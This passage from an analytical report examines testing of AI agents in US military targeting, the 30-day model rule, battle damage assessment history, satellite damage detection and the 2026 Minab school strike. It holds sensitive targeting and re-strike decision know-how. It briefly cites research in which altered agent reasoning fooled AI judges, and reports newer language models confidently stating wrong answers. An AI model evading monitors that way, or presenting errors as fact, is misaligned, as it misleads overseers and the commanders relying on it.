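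Testers could check whether memory is responsible by keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent, with its original memory, and giving it the same sample of live inputs as the agent in service. If only the agent in service nominates the fuel convoy, its stored notes are a likely cause. The frozen copy will gradually become a less useful guide to the right answer, because its memory contains nothing about events since approval.

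The study's conclusions about agents come from reasoning about how they work, not from trials in a headquarters, and many of the proposed methods appear only in preprints. Classified programmes may already use better methods. The study also does not settle how to show that human supervision of agents works, which is the safeguard the Pentagon mentions most often.

### The Agent Network

The Pentagon launched its Agent Network on 25 June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The work builds on Palantir's command software and on agent-coordination tools from Lumbra, a smaller company. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses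 include predictive targeting, and that the Pentagon wants units to draw agents from a common network instead of building their own.

The department says the network doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". It hasn't published pass marks, retest triggers or expiry dates with that promise, or explained how much the agents remember between sessions. If the agents keep notes, those notes could change how they behave, so a test in June would be weak evidence about their behaviour in December.

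A common network would make some testing easier, because one team could log every agent's actions and block forbidden ones in one place. It could also spread a bad update or a false note to several commands at once. Testers could start with one command, one task and a fixed list of sources, then replay the same scenarios every week. If a source or an agent were added, the system would have to be reviewed for approval again.

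Keeping track of many agents may be harder than testing any one of them. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official outside the programme said that many Pentagon offices were beginning to deploy agents and that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge. War on the Rocks reports that the department missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include the Agent Network.

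### The 30-day rule

In its January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange deliveries so that the latest models can be deployed "within 30 days of public release". This will be a primary criterion when the department buys models. The rule requires that deployment be possible within that time but doesn't order a targeting cell to switch models, although commentators often describe it as a duty to adopt every new model within a month.

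However, the rest of the memo strongly favours switching. It lists testing among the "blockers" to eliminate and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It also requires officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said barriers such as testing and network authorisation now count as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

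There is a good case for speed. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Suppose a new model gets 2% of intelligence summaries wrong and the old one 4%. A headquarters that produces 1,000 summaries a day would produce 3,000 more wrong ones if it waited 150 days for the new model instead of switching at once. This argument depends on the new model being better at that particular job, which somebody has to test.

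### How newer language models err

A newer or more capable model isn't always the safer choice. *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than admitting that it doesn't know, when it fails to answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

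These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, the first would answer about 24 of the remaining 40 wrongly and respond "I don't know" to 16. At 4%, the second would give one or two wrong answers. A staff officer could rely on the second model's answers far more, although both answer the same number of questions correctly.

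The test doesn't cover military intelligence, and a model summarising supplied documents may do better than one answering from memory. Still, a headquarters that changed supplier could get a more capable model that also states many more errors with confidence. The commentator thezvi found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. A regression test for targeting staff should therefore include vague orders and questions with no answer in the files.

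### What fits into 30 days

Running 3,000 questions ten times each, at ten seconds per answer, would take 50 minutes with 100 parallel sessions. Scoring the 30,000 answers would take much longer. If an expert needs two minutes per answer, the work takes 1,000 hours, or about four weeks for a team of six. Another AI model could do most of the scoring, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised an AI judge's false positives by up to 90%, so people would still need to check a sample of the scores.

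A crew trial also fits within 30 days, since a crew needs about 40 hours to work through 2,000 recommendations with 20 planted errors. A large field exercise probably doesn't, unless one happens to take place that month. A 30-day test can't show what an agent will do with 60 days of accumulated memory.

Authorisation to run on the network is slower still, taking three to six months or longer across the services, according to Courtney (2026) in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. He adds that one service's test evidence carries no formal weight with another, so a model may have to start again when it moves from the Air Force to the Navy.

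The shortage of evaluators makes retesting harder. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose frontier models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks. If each company releases a model every three months, that makes 32 releases a year. Testing a single use of each model with a team of six for four weeks would take 768 person-weeks, or about 17 full-time evaluators. The operational test office lost roughly half its staff in last year's cuts, and its AI manual doesn't cover generative models. The Pentagon's Responsible AI office began to build clearer test processes this spring but then lost staff. War on the Rocks reports that in practice the department relies on benchmarks that the vendors supply.

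Adoption has been slower than the rule suggests. In June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that ChatGPT would soon join the Pentagon's general AI portal for sensitive but unclassified work. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that it arrived on 31 August, together with Grok.

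Courtney recommends tiered certification. Office staff could then get a new model within 30 days for drafting letters, while targeting cells keep the old one until the regression and crew tests are finished. The January memo seems to allow this, because a model can be available on the network without being approved for every job.

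## How battle damage assessment works and how far it can be automated

Retesting needs fresh data, and combat strikes are the most realistic source because the enemy, the weather and the pressure on the crew are all real. But testers can learn from a strike only if somebody finds out what it did, which is the purpose of battle damage assessment, the last step of the sensor-to-strike chain. Commanders also use these assessments to decide whether to strike again, and they often can't wait for a thorough one.

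### Physical damage, function and the wider system

American doctrine assesses damage at three levels. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) teaches the official method in five days. Applied to the missile launcher, it looks roughly like this:

| Level | Question | Main evidence | Usual reporting goal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Did the missile hit, and what did it break? | Crew reports, drone or cockpit video, a first image | 1 to 2 hours after the evidence arrives | Whether to look again, or strike again after a clear miss |
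| Loss of function | Can the launcher still fire, and how long would repairs take? | Several kinds of intelligence, plus data on the weapon used | 4 to 6 hours | Whether to strike again |
| Target system | Can the enemy's missile force still fire as often? | All sources, read by specialists on that force | Daily or slower | Whether to change the campaign's targets |

The answers can differ greatly between levels. During the 1991 Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, teased his intelligence officer for calling a bridge 50% destroyed because two of its four spans were down. The figure was a fair description of the physical damage, but nothing could cross the bridge. Physical damage could also overstate the loss of function. Coalition bombs punched holes in the roofs of Iraqi aircraft shelters, but the Iraqis could sweep out a damaged shelter and keep using it.

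A launcher with a cracked hydraulic pipe might look undamaged from above but be unable to raise its missile. Destroying a launcher might make little difference to the missile force. If the enemy has 50 launchers but only 20 missiles left, it can lose several launchers and still fire every missile.

Analysts grade physical damage from none to destroyed and give each judgement a confidence rating. On the usual scale, "confirmed" means at least 95% likely, "probable" means 50% to 95%, and "possible" means less than 50%. The two scales are easy to confuse. A launcher rated "destroyed, possible" may be ready to fire, and analysts may have seen it less clearly than one rated "light damage, confirmed".

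The reporting goals cover only the time after the evidence arrives, and getting the evidence can take much longer. In Vietnam, analysts typically sent out a report about 12 hours after an aircraft photographed an anti-aircraft missile site, but the enemy could move the site in four hours. In Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002, urgent assessments from national agencies still took five to twelve hours, and ordinary ones took up to 48 hours. Planners could shorten the wait by scheduling an important strike just before a satellite passed over.

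Staff may also disagree about what "destroyed" means. Early in the Afghan war, the air commander's staff examined 25 bombed enemy aircraft, judged them all beyond repair and reported them as destroyed. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the campaign, later asked why the count was only two. Anyone who combines assessments from different headquarters needs to check that they used the same definition.

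### Harm to civilians

A strike can succeed at all three levels and still kill civilians. In February 1991, American stealth aircraft bombed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which planners believed was a command post. The bombs hit the bunker as intended and killed hundreds of civilians sheltering inside. Analysts in the Gulf War used cockpit video to reassure commanders that bombs had struck the right buildings in Baghdad, but the video couldn't show who was in them.

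Looking for civilian harm means collecting evidence beyond overhead video, such as hospital and burial records, witness accounts, residents' photographs and information on who normally used the building. Overhead video that shows no casualties is weak evidence that there were none. Suppose 10% of strikes in a city kill civilians, and video shows signs of the deaths in only one in five of those strikes. When the video shows nothing, the chance that civilians died falls from 10% to about 8%. If nobody looks further, the strike will probably go into the records as having harmed no civilians.

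### How much one report should change

Take 100 strikes on launchers with a missile that destroys its target 80% of the time. Analysts report a destroyed launcher as destroyed 90% of the time, and mistakenly report a surviving launcher as destroyed 20% of the time:

| | Reported destroyed | Reported intact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really destroyed | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Really intact | 4 | 16 | 20 |
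| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Of the 76 launchers reported destroyed, 72 really are, so the report raises the chance of destruction from 80% to about 95%. (The exact figure is 94.7%, which just misses "confirmed".) Of the 24 reported intact, eight are destroyed, so that report lowers the chance to 33%. This is Bayes' rule:

P(destroyed, given the report) = P(report, given destroyed) × P(destroyed) / P(report)

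An "intact" report is less reliable than it seems because the first missiles destroyed most of the launchers. A commander who orders a second missile after every such report will waste a third of those missiles, but the policy is still a good one. If the second missile also works 80% of the time, this policy uses 24 missiles and leaves about seven launchers in action. Firing a second missile at all 100 launchers would leave four, but would use another 76 missiles.

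These calculations assume that the two missiles fail independently. A second missile fired at the same wrong coordinates will miss too, so staff should try to find out why the first strike failed before repeating it.

A second look can help if it is independent of the first. If staff receive an "intact" report and send another sensor with the same error rates, a second "intact" report lowers the chance that the target was destroyed from 33% to 6%, while a "destroyed" report raises it to 69%. A second analyst looking at the same smoky image would add much less information.

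Whether to wait for a report depends on what is at stake. It is worth striking again if

(1 − p) × s × V > c

where p is the chance that the launcher is already destroyed, s is the chance that a second missile would work, V is the harm a surviving launcher could do, and c is the cost of the second strike. That cost includes the danger to anyone who has come to help the injured. If V is ten times c and s is 0.8, a second strike makes sense when the launcher has more than a 12.5% chance of having survived. It does after an "intact" report and doesn't after a "destroyed" one. If V is 30 times c, the threshold falls to about 4%, so a second strike makes sense even after a "destroyed" report. In that case neither report would change the decision, and the commander gains nothing by waiting for one.

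The starting figure of 80% matters as much as the report. If the missile was poorly suited to the target and had only a 30% chance of destroying it, a "destroyed" report would raise that chance to 66%. Staff get the starting figure from weapons tests and earlier strikes, so an error in that data can affect every later assessment.

### The Gulf War

The 1991 air campaign overwhelmed the people assessing it. U-2 reconnaissance aircraft alone brought back 1.3 million feet of film, and analysts selected more than 53,000 images for printing. Precision bombs often left only a small hole, with most of the damage inside. Some aircraft recorded the impact, but the fireball hid the result. The A-10 and F-16 generally recorded only the weapon's release.

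GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that several major targets had suffered less damage than a Pentagon report to Congress suggested. GAO calculated that coalition aircraft dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target they destroyed, although the contractors and the Pentagon had spoken of one laser-guided bomb per target. Part of the difference arose because some targets needed several bombs, but poor damage assessment also led to unnecessary repeat strikes. Delays in assessment could also prevent necessary strikes. Staff waited six days for an adequate assessment of a suspected underground nuclear site, and the war ended before anyone could recommend bombing it again.

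Tanks were the hardest to count. According to GAO, pilots sometimes couldn't tell a tank from a truck, or whether somebody had already destroyed it. Two crews could therefore claim the same wreck. Army analysts knew the claims were too high and discounted them, eventually crediting A-10 pilots with only a third of the tanks they reported. Even so, a House inquiry in 1993 concluded that the command had overstated tank losses in three Republican Guard divisions by 100%, and perhaps as much as 134%. At the higher figure, fewer than half of the tanks counted as destroyed actually were.

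National agencies, working only from their own imagery, made more cautious damage estimates than those from the field. Their estimates were not necessarily more accurate, because a tank can be useless without looking damaged from above. After the war, the Pentagon standardised its terms and report formats and gave the commander running a campaign the final word on its damage assessments. This cleared up some of the confusion about which estimate was official, but did not settle which was right.

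### Kosovo's missing tanks

NATO had a chance to check its figures after the 1999 air war against Yugoslavia, because its troops then occupied Kosovo. A team visited strike sites on the ground and compared what it found with pilots' reports, video and other intelligence. The count changed considerably:

| | Pentagon estimate, June 1999 | NATO review, September 1999 | Wrecks, as reported by Newsweek in 2000 |
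|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

Pilots had reported hitting 181 tanks. The September review removed decoys, repeated strikes on the same vehicle and unsupported claims, leaving 93 successful strikes. Newsweek's much lower numbers came from an Air Force report that the magazine said officials had suppressed.

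The last two columns measure different things. A "successful strike" needed supporting evidence that a weapon had hit a vehicle, but the vehicle might have been repairable. A wreck count includes only the wrecks still there at the time of the count, and Yugoslav forces had time to tow damaged vehicles away. The number of tanks destroyed was therefore probably higher than 14. A number close to 93 is much less plausible, because most of the destroyed tanks would have had to disappear.

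Decoys account for part of the error. Yugoslav troops built imitation tanks and guns, and from several thousand metres up a burning imitation looks much like a burning tank. An assessor who checks only whether the object is burning will count the strike as a success. Someone also has to re-check what the object was, preferably with evidence that the original crew didn't use.

### Fordow

On 22 June 2025 American B-2 bombers dropped 12 GBU-57 bombs, each weighing about 13 tonnes, on Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. Within hours President Trump said that Iran's main enrichment sites had been "completely and totally obliterated". Two days later the press reported a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by a few months. On 25 June the director of the CIA said that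 several key sites had been destroyed and would take years to rebuild. In early July the Pentagon estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by one to two years.

These statements were partly about different levels of damage. "Obliterated" describes physical damage, the CIA described a loss of function at particular sites, and the DIA and Pentagon estimated the effect on the whole nuclear programme. The attack could have destroyed a plant but set the programme back only months if Iran had kept enough centrifuges and enriched uranium elsewhere. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors couldn't establish where it was after the attack.

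There was also little evidence. The Bulwark describes damage assessment as one of the DIA's principal duties and says the agency uses imagery, signals and human reporting. Two days after a strike on a buried plant, most of the evidence is likely to be imagery. Satellite pictures of Fordow showed neat holes in the ridge above the plant, but the bombs would have left such holes whether or not they wrecked the halls below. Suppose analysts would see the holes 98% of the time if the halls were destroyed and 90% of the time if they weren't. Seeing them would raise the estimated chance of destruction from 80% to only about 81%. Almost all the confidence in such an assessment comes from the starting estimate, which depends on models of the rock, the bomb and the building.

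The DIA reportedly labeled its assessment "low confidence." In intelligence reports, that phrase refers to the quality of the evidence, not to whether the conclusion is probably false. Many people in the public debate ignored the label and treated a preliminary assessment as final.

Weapon tests matter more when nobody can see the damage. In its fiscal 2025 report, the operational test office advised the Air Force to complete adequate testing of a new smart fuze for the GBU-57 bomb, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Advises Completion Of Adequate Testing For Large Penetrator Smart Fuze*. The fuze determines when the bomb explodes. If it goes off too early, the bomb could leave the same hole on the surface but do much less damage underground.

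Later evidence pointed to severe damage at Fordow. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said within days that the plant's centrifuges were no longer working because such delicate machines could not survive the vibration. Iran's foreign minister acknowledged serious and heavy damage. In July, NBC News reported a newer American assessment that Fordow was mostly destroyed but two other sites were less badly damaged. This evidence suggests that the CIA's statement described Fordow more accurately than the DIA's first estimate, but it doesn't settle how far the strikes delayed the programme. In November 2025, inspectors still hadn't been inside the bombed plants or verified the uranium stockpile.

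### Comparing images by computer

Operation Epic Fury averaged about 340 targets a day. At that pace, a 20-minute first review of each strike would take 113 hours of analysts' time a day, which is a good reason to let software do some of the work. The Pentagon has apparently published no error rates for Maven's post-strike tools, but public research on building damage gives some idea of what such software can do.

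A typical program starts with two satellite images of the same place, taken before and after the strike. It aligns them, outlines each building in the earlier image, and compares that area in both. A neural network then assigns each building a damage level. Subtracting one image from the other would produce many false alarms, because shadows, seasons and the satellite's angle also change between images.

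*Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (Knight, 2022) describes how a Google team compared four program designs on buildings hit by the 2010 Haiti earthquake. The best one converted each image into abstract features before subtracting one set from the other, which made it less sensitive to poor alignment between the images. Its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen damaged building a higher damage score than a randomly chosen undamaged one.

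The best-known public dataset is xBD, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit created for a 2019 competition called xView2. The released version has 850,736 building outlines over about 45,000 square kilometres and covers 19 disasters. It counts each building twice, before and after the disaster, so it contains about 425,000 buildings. Labellers placed them in four categories:

- **No damage:** the building looks undisturbed.
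- **Minor damage:** for example, part of the roof is missing or there are visible cracks.
- **Major damage:** part of a wall or the roof has collapsed, or water or mud surrounds the building.
- **Destroyed:** the building has collapsed, burned out or disappeared.

About three-quarters of the buildings with a damage label in the dataset are undamaged. A simple model published with the dataset as a starting point for competitors could often recognise undamaged and destroyed buildings, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.66 and 0.47. It did very poorly on the categories in between, scoring 0.14 for minor damage and 0.01 for major damage.

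The winning entry in the competition scored about 0.80 overall. Finding the buildings counted for 30% of that score and classifying the damage for 70%. The organisers combined the four damage scores with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the weakest, to prevent competitors from ignoring the difficult categories. A model that scored 0.9 in three categories and 0.5 in the fourth would receive a damage score of 0.75 instead of the ordinary average of 0.8. Knight reports that responders used some of the top programs during the 2020 California wildfires.

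A good score on xBD doesn't show that a program can assess missile strikes. The floods and hurricanes in xBD damage whole neighbourhoods, often in ways that are obvious from above, whereas a missile may make only a small hole in a building and wreck one floor. xBD's images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres, so a hole a metre wide covers around nine pixels. A labeller could reasonably put that building in the minor damage category even if everything inside it was destroyed.

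### Results from Syria, Ukraine and Gaza

One team also used images of six Syrian cities to train a network to recognise rubble and bomb craters. Knight reports an AUC above 0.9 but an average precision of just over 0.42. Precision was low because damaged buildings were rare, just as launchers are rare among ordinary vehicles.

The team reduced errors by comparing each result with those for neighbouring areas and for earlier and later dates. A flattened building usually stays flat, so if one image appears to show damage but the images before and after it show an intact roof, the damage finding is probably a mistake. This method works well for reconstructing the history of a war, but a commander deciding whether to fire again has no later images to compare.

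Satellite-guided bombs can hit a target through cloud that blocks ordinary cameras, and in 2002 American officers complained that decision-makers would accept only ordinary satellite photographs as proof of damage. Radar works through cloud. A standing building reflects radar pulses in much the same way on each satellite pass, and the pattern changes when the building collapses.

Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek used this effect in a 2025 study of Gaza. Using free radar data from European satellites, they detected 92.5% of the damage that United Nations analysts had marked, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. They estimated that 191,263 buildings, about three-fifths of the total, had been damaged or destroyed after a year of war. The comparison measures agreement with the analysts' reading of satellite images, so it can't reveal damage that both methods missed.

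With the same error rates, the program's detections would be much less reliable after a limited strike. About 99% of them would be correct where 60% of buildings are damaged, but only 44% where 1% are damaged. The satellites also take days to return, and their images lack the detail needed to assess a single truck, so the method is better suited to surveying a city than to deciding whether to strike a launcher again.

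Programs may do worse on buildings unlike those in their training data. Ollie Ballinger reported an AUC of 0.88 in Ukraine but 0.81 in Gaza for a simpler radar method. The Google team adapted its model to a new region with a small set of labelled local examples. In a war, somebody has to obtain those examples after the first strikes, probably before anyone can inspect the buildings on the ground.

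Software can already help most with the first level of assessment, by sorting hundreds of sites by visible damage and sending the unclear ones to analysts first. Loss of function, the second level, is harder to assess because the program would need information about what was inside the building and how it worked. The third level depends partly on decisions the enemy hasn't made yet, such as whether to repair a factory or move production elsewhere.

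### Using strikes as test data

An assessed strike can serve as a test of the chain only if the force keeps the whole record: the original image, the algorithm's mark on it, the coordinates at each handover, the strike order, the point of impact and the later assessment. Engineers who know that the missile landed 50 metres behind a moving truck, for example, can look for a clock error, but they wouldn't know where to look if the report contained only "target not destroyed".

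Damage assessments often fail to reach the people who need them. A Pentagon test programme in the early 2000s studied damage assessment in exercises and real operations, and found that immediate reports, especially those on mobile targets, didn't reach decision-makers in the air and ground headquarters. It tried fixes such as adding boxes for post-strike results to the planning software that operations and intelligence staff shared. Exercises have often left out damage assessment. Organisers long saved time by inventing the reports, so analysts had little practice when the Gulf War began.

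Assessment errors also distort the success rate. In the earlier example, analysts reported 76% of launchers destroyed when the true figure was 80%. If testers know the analysts' error rates, they can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − false "destroyed" rate) / (correct "destroyed" rate − false "destroyed" rate)

Here that gives (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.80. To measure the two error rates, testers could park old vehicles on a range, destroy some, damage others only internally and leave the rest alone, then give images of them to analysts who don't know which is which. If the tests are done under clear skies, the measured error rates will be too low for a war fought under less clear ones.

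Strike records can help estimate how often strikes hit the right object, but they are of very little use for estimating recall, because they leave out missed launchers and correct recommendations that staff rejected.

The most serious problem arises when the sensor-to-strike chain is also used to assess its own strikes. Suppose a recogniser has mistaken 50 fuel tankers for launchers in a campaign of 1,000 strikes. If the assessment software takes the target's identity from the strike order and checks only for a burnt vehicle, it will record 50 destroyed launchers, and retraining the recogniser on those records would reinforce the mistake. The chain's measured success rate could reach 100% even though one strike in 20 hit a misidentified vehicle.

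A location error can go undetected in the same way, through another common-cause failure. If a faulty map conversion sends a missile 300 metres from the truck, and software uses the same coordinates to request the follow-up image, the image will show a fresh crater at the target coordinates in the order.

After the Fordow strike, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the military deliberately leaves damage assessment to the intelligence agencies so that it doesn't judge its own work. This separation guards against wishful thinking, but an agency that takes the target's identity and position from the military's file can still repeat an error in that file.

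A force could guard against this by choosing 100 strikes at random and giving them to analysts who see neither the target label nor the algorithm's marks. The analysts would use another sensor, witness reports or a ground inspection to record what was at the site before the strike. If 5% of all strikes had hit the wrong kind of vehicle, a sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. The analysts would still have to recognise the mistake, which can be difficult with a burnt-out truck, so the force should keep the images from before the strike even when the target no longer seems to matter.

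## The Minab school strike of February 2026, stage by stage

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The missiles apparently hit the coordinates that planners had chosen. The planners thought the building was still part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, as it had been until about ten years earlier.

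The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, so most of what outsiders know about the decisions comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published there in September. The Los Angeles Times' June article, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), also came from Bloomberg, so the two don't independently confirm each other. CNN, the New York Times and the Associated Press have their own unnamed sources, but some of them may be the same people. The evidence about the building is much stronger, because anyone can buy satellite images of it.

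### Counting the dead

The missiles struck at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, which is a school day in Iran. Staff had already started calling parents because bombs were falling on Tehran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264.

The monitoring group Airwars made the most careful count. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026), Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. Bloomberg also gives a figure of 123 children, which may well come from Airwars' list. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives Amnesty International's count. Cohen's CNN story, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*,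 gives one version of the Iranian state media's figures, and a July letter from Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) gives another estimate.

| Count | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 named |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media, according to the Associated Press | 168 | not given |
| Iranian state media, according to Cohen | 182 | 168 |
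| Senators' letter | at least 175 | about 120 |

The number 168 appears both as the total death toll and as the number of children killed. Someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children, because 168 fits the top of Airwars' range for total deaths but is 45 more than the number of dead children Airwars could name. A list of names gives only a minimum, since researchers couldn't visit the site, Iran had shut down the internet, and many of the bodies were unrecognisable.

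The number of missiles is also uncertain. Officials cited by Bloomberg say two hit the school and its grounds, Just Security counts three on the compound, and the Associated Press couldn't establish how many hit the school itself.

### The building and its record

The school building once stood inside the naval base. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separated the two by 2016. The watchtowers near the building had also been removed, three public entrances opened, the walls painted blue and pink, and a sports field marked out. The school had its own website. A satellite image from December 2025 showed dozens of children in the yard, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises a CNN report.

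The American record of the site did not change. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had supplied data labelling the building as a military target, and that officers at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, used the data to create the coordinates. The officers were supposed to check the data, and when DIA data are old, intelligence staff are expected to update them with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

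An expiry date on the record could have forced staff to review it again, but that might not have been enough. Bloomberg's sources say staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without updating the target database. Nobody has said publicly what they looked at. If they only confirmed that the building was still standing, each review would have made an old label look more recent than it was.

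A better check would have been to show analysts the image without the label and ask them what the building was. The Los Angeles Times cites a New York Times report that targeting staff were using imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. That imagery would date from about 2019, when the new walls, separate entrances and playground markings were already visible from above. Depending on its quality and angle, it may well have shown a school, so the staff needed to question the label at least as much as they needed a newer image.

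### The analyst's remark in 2019

In 2019, one analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to Bloomberg's sources. The tool was not connected to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official source for targets, and the note never reached commanders.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Bloomberg describes remarks about changes to the site, while a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. If the warning had reached the right database, the word "school" probably would have stopped a strike, but a note about a new wall might not have.

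MIDB dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. GAO wrote in 2020 that it was "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule, and the unpublished targeting manual of April 2026 still treats MIDB as authoritative. At least two systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically had no link to MIDB.

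A simple interface test could have exposed this gap. Testers would note in the analyst's tool that a fictional barracks had become a clinic, then check whether the remark appeared beside the barracks in the target database. They wouldn't need any AI or a real target. If the remark didn't appear, someone could have copied the existing remarks into the database by hand until engineers connected the two systems.

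The no-strike list offered little protection either, because target developers didn't know the building was a school. Wes Bryant, a critic of the administration who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the lists were out of date, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts stopped the centre's work on updating them. The April manual also names MIDB as the national database for no-strike lists, so the target and the safeguard against hitting it depended on the same database. The same common-cause failure led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

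Testers could have measured how many schools the no-strike list missed by choosing 200 Iranian schools from public maps and checking whether each was on it. If only 120 were, commanders would have known that the list missed about two schools in five. The testers could have started with schools near military bases. The Minab school was one of more than 30 with the same name, set up for children of families tied to the Guard and other state institutions.

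### Warnings that commanders set aside

CNN's sources said that MIDB and MARS both marked old records that needed checking, and that adding a target to a strike list required a senior officer's approval. Two of the sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, quotes one source as saying, "It was obviously old info."

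Analysts tried to update thousands of records before the war but couldn't finish. They started with mobile targets and with sites that threatened American forces. This order was reasonable for protecting those forces, but it left fixed buildings until last. A second ranking, by the number of civilians a mistake could kill, would have moved a large building beside a town much higher.

A complete update was probably impossible in the time. In 2017 the Pentagon began updating several thousand old targets in North Korea, and the most important ones alone took more than a year. A quick look at the opening targets was more feasible. Comparing a recent image of each of 1,000 sites with its record, at 15 minutes per site, would have taken 250 hours of work, or ten hours for a team of 25. The analysts would have missed many subtler errors, such as a barracks that had become a clinic without any change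 to the outside, but a painted playground would have been easier to spot.

The number of opening targets that carried a warning isn't publicly known. If 50 of 1,000 did, commanders ignored a useful signal. If 900 did, the warnings gave them almost no help in deciding which records to check first, and the designers should have added the age of the image and the type of building. Testers could have found out whether the warnings helped by planting obsolete records in an exercise and counting how many the officers approved. Designers could also have made the software block any old record until an analyst attached a new image, although commanders would then have had to accept a shorter target list or a later start.

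### Vetting and the civilian harm team

American doctrine includes a further check called target vetting, in which officials assess whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. They review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is, so they should have looked for evidence like the 2019 remark.

Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom did review targets before the war, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it remains unclear whether commanders started the formal vetting process. Making that process compulsory could help if they skipped it, but not if they carried it out and the school passed.

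Civilian harm specialists might also have noticed the school, since their work includes mapping who lives and works around a target. Their review wasn't compulsory but had become routine in recent years. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one, and officials told Bloomberg that no specialist reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the specialists out of planning, and they didn't know whether a review would have raised doubts. Specialists who relied on MIDB could have missed the school too, but they would have had a better chance of finding it if they had checked an ordinary online map.

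Correcting the record would not by itself have protected the pupils. The school stood less than 100 yards from the naval installation, according to Military Times, and Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has described the installation as an active cruise missile base. Planners who knew about the school would still have had to decide whether to attack the base at night or leave the buildings nearest the school alone.

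### A thousand targets and the role of Maven

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This was roughly three times the average daily rate for Operation Epic Fury. Staff had prepared the target lists beforehand, so the strike rate doesn't show how quickly people reviewed targets. But officials told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming opening attack had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that Maven did in minutes much of the list-making that had taken staff hours in earlier wars.

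With so many targets, even a very accurate process would probably make mistakes. Commanders who triple the number of targets therefore need either a lower error rate or checks concentrated on the sites where an error would kill the most people.

Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. The Los Angeles Times reports that investigators found some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the software. This looks like automation bias, as they expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why they did.

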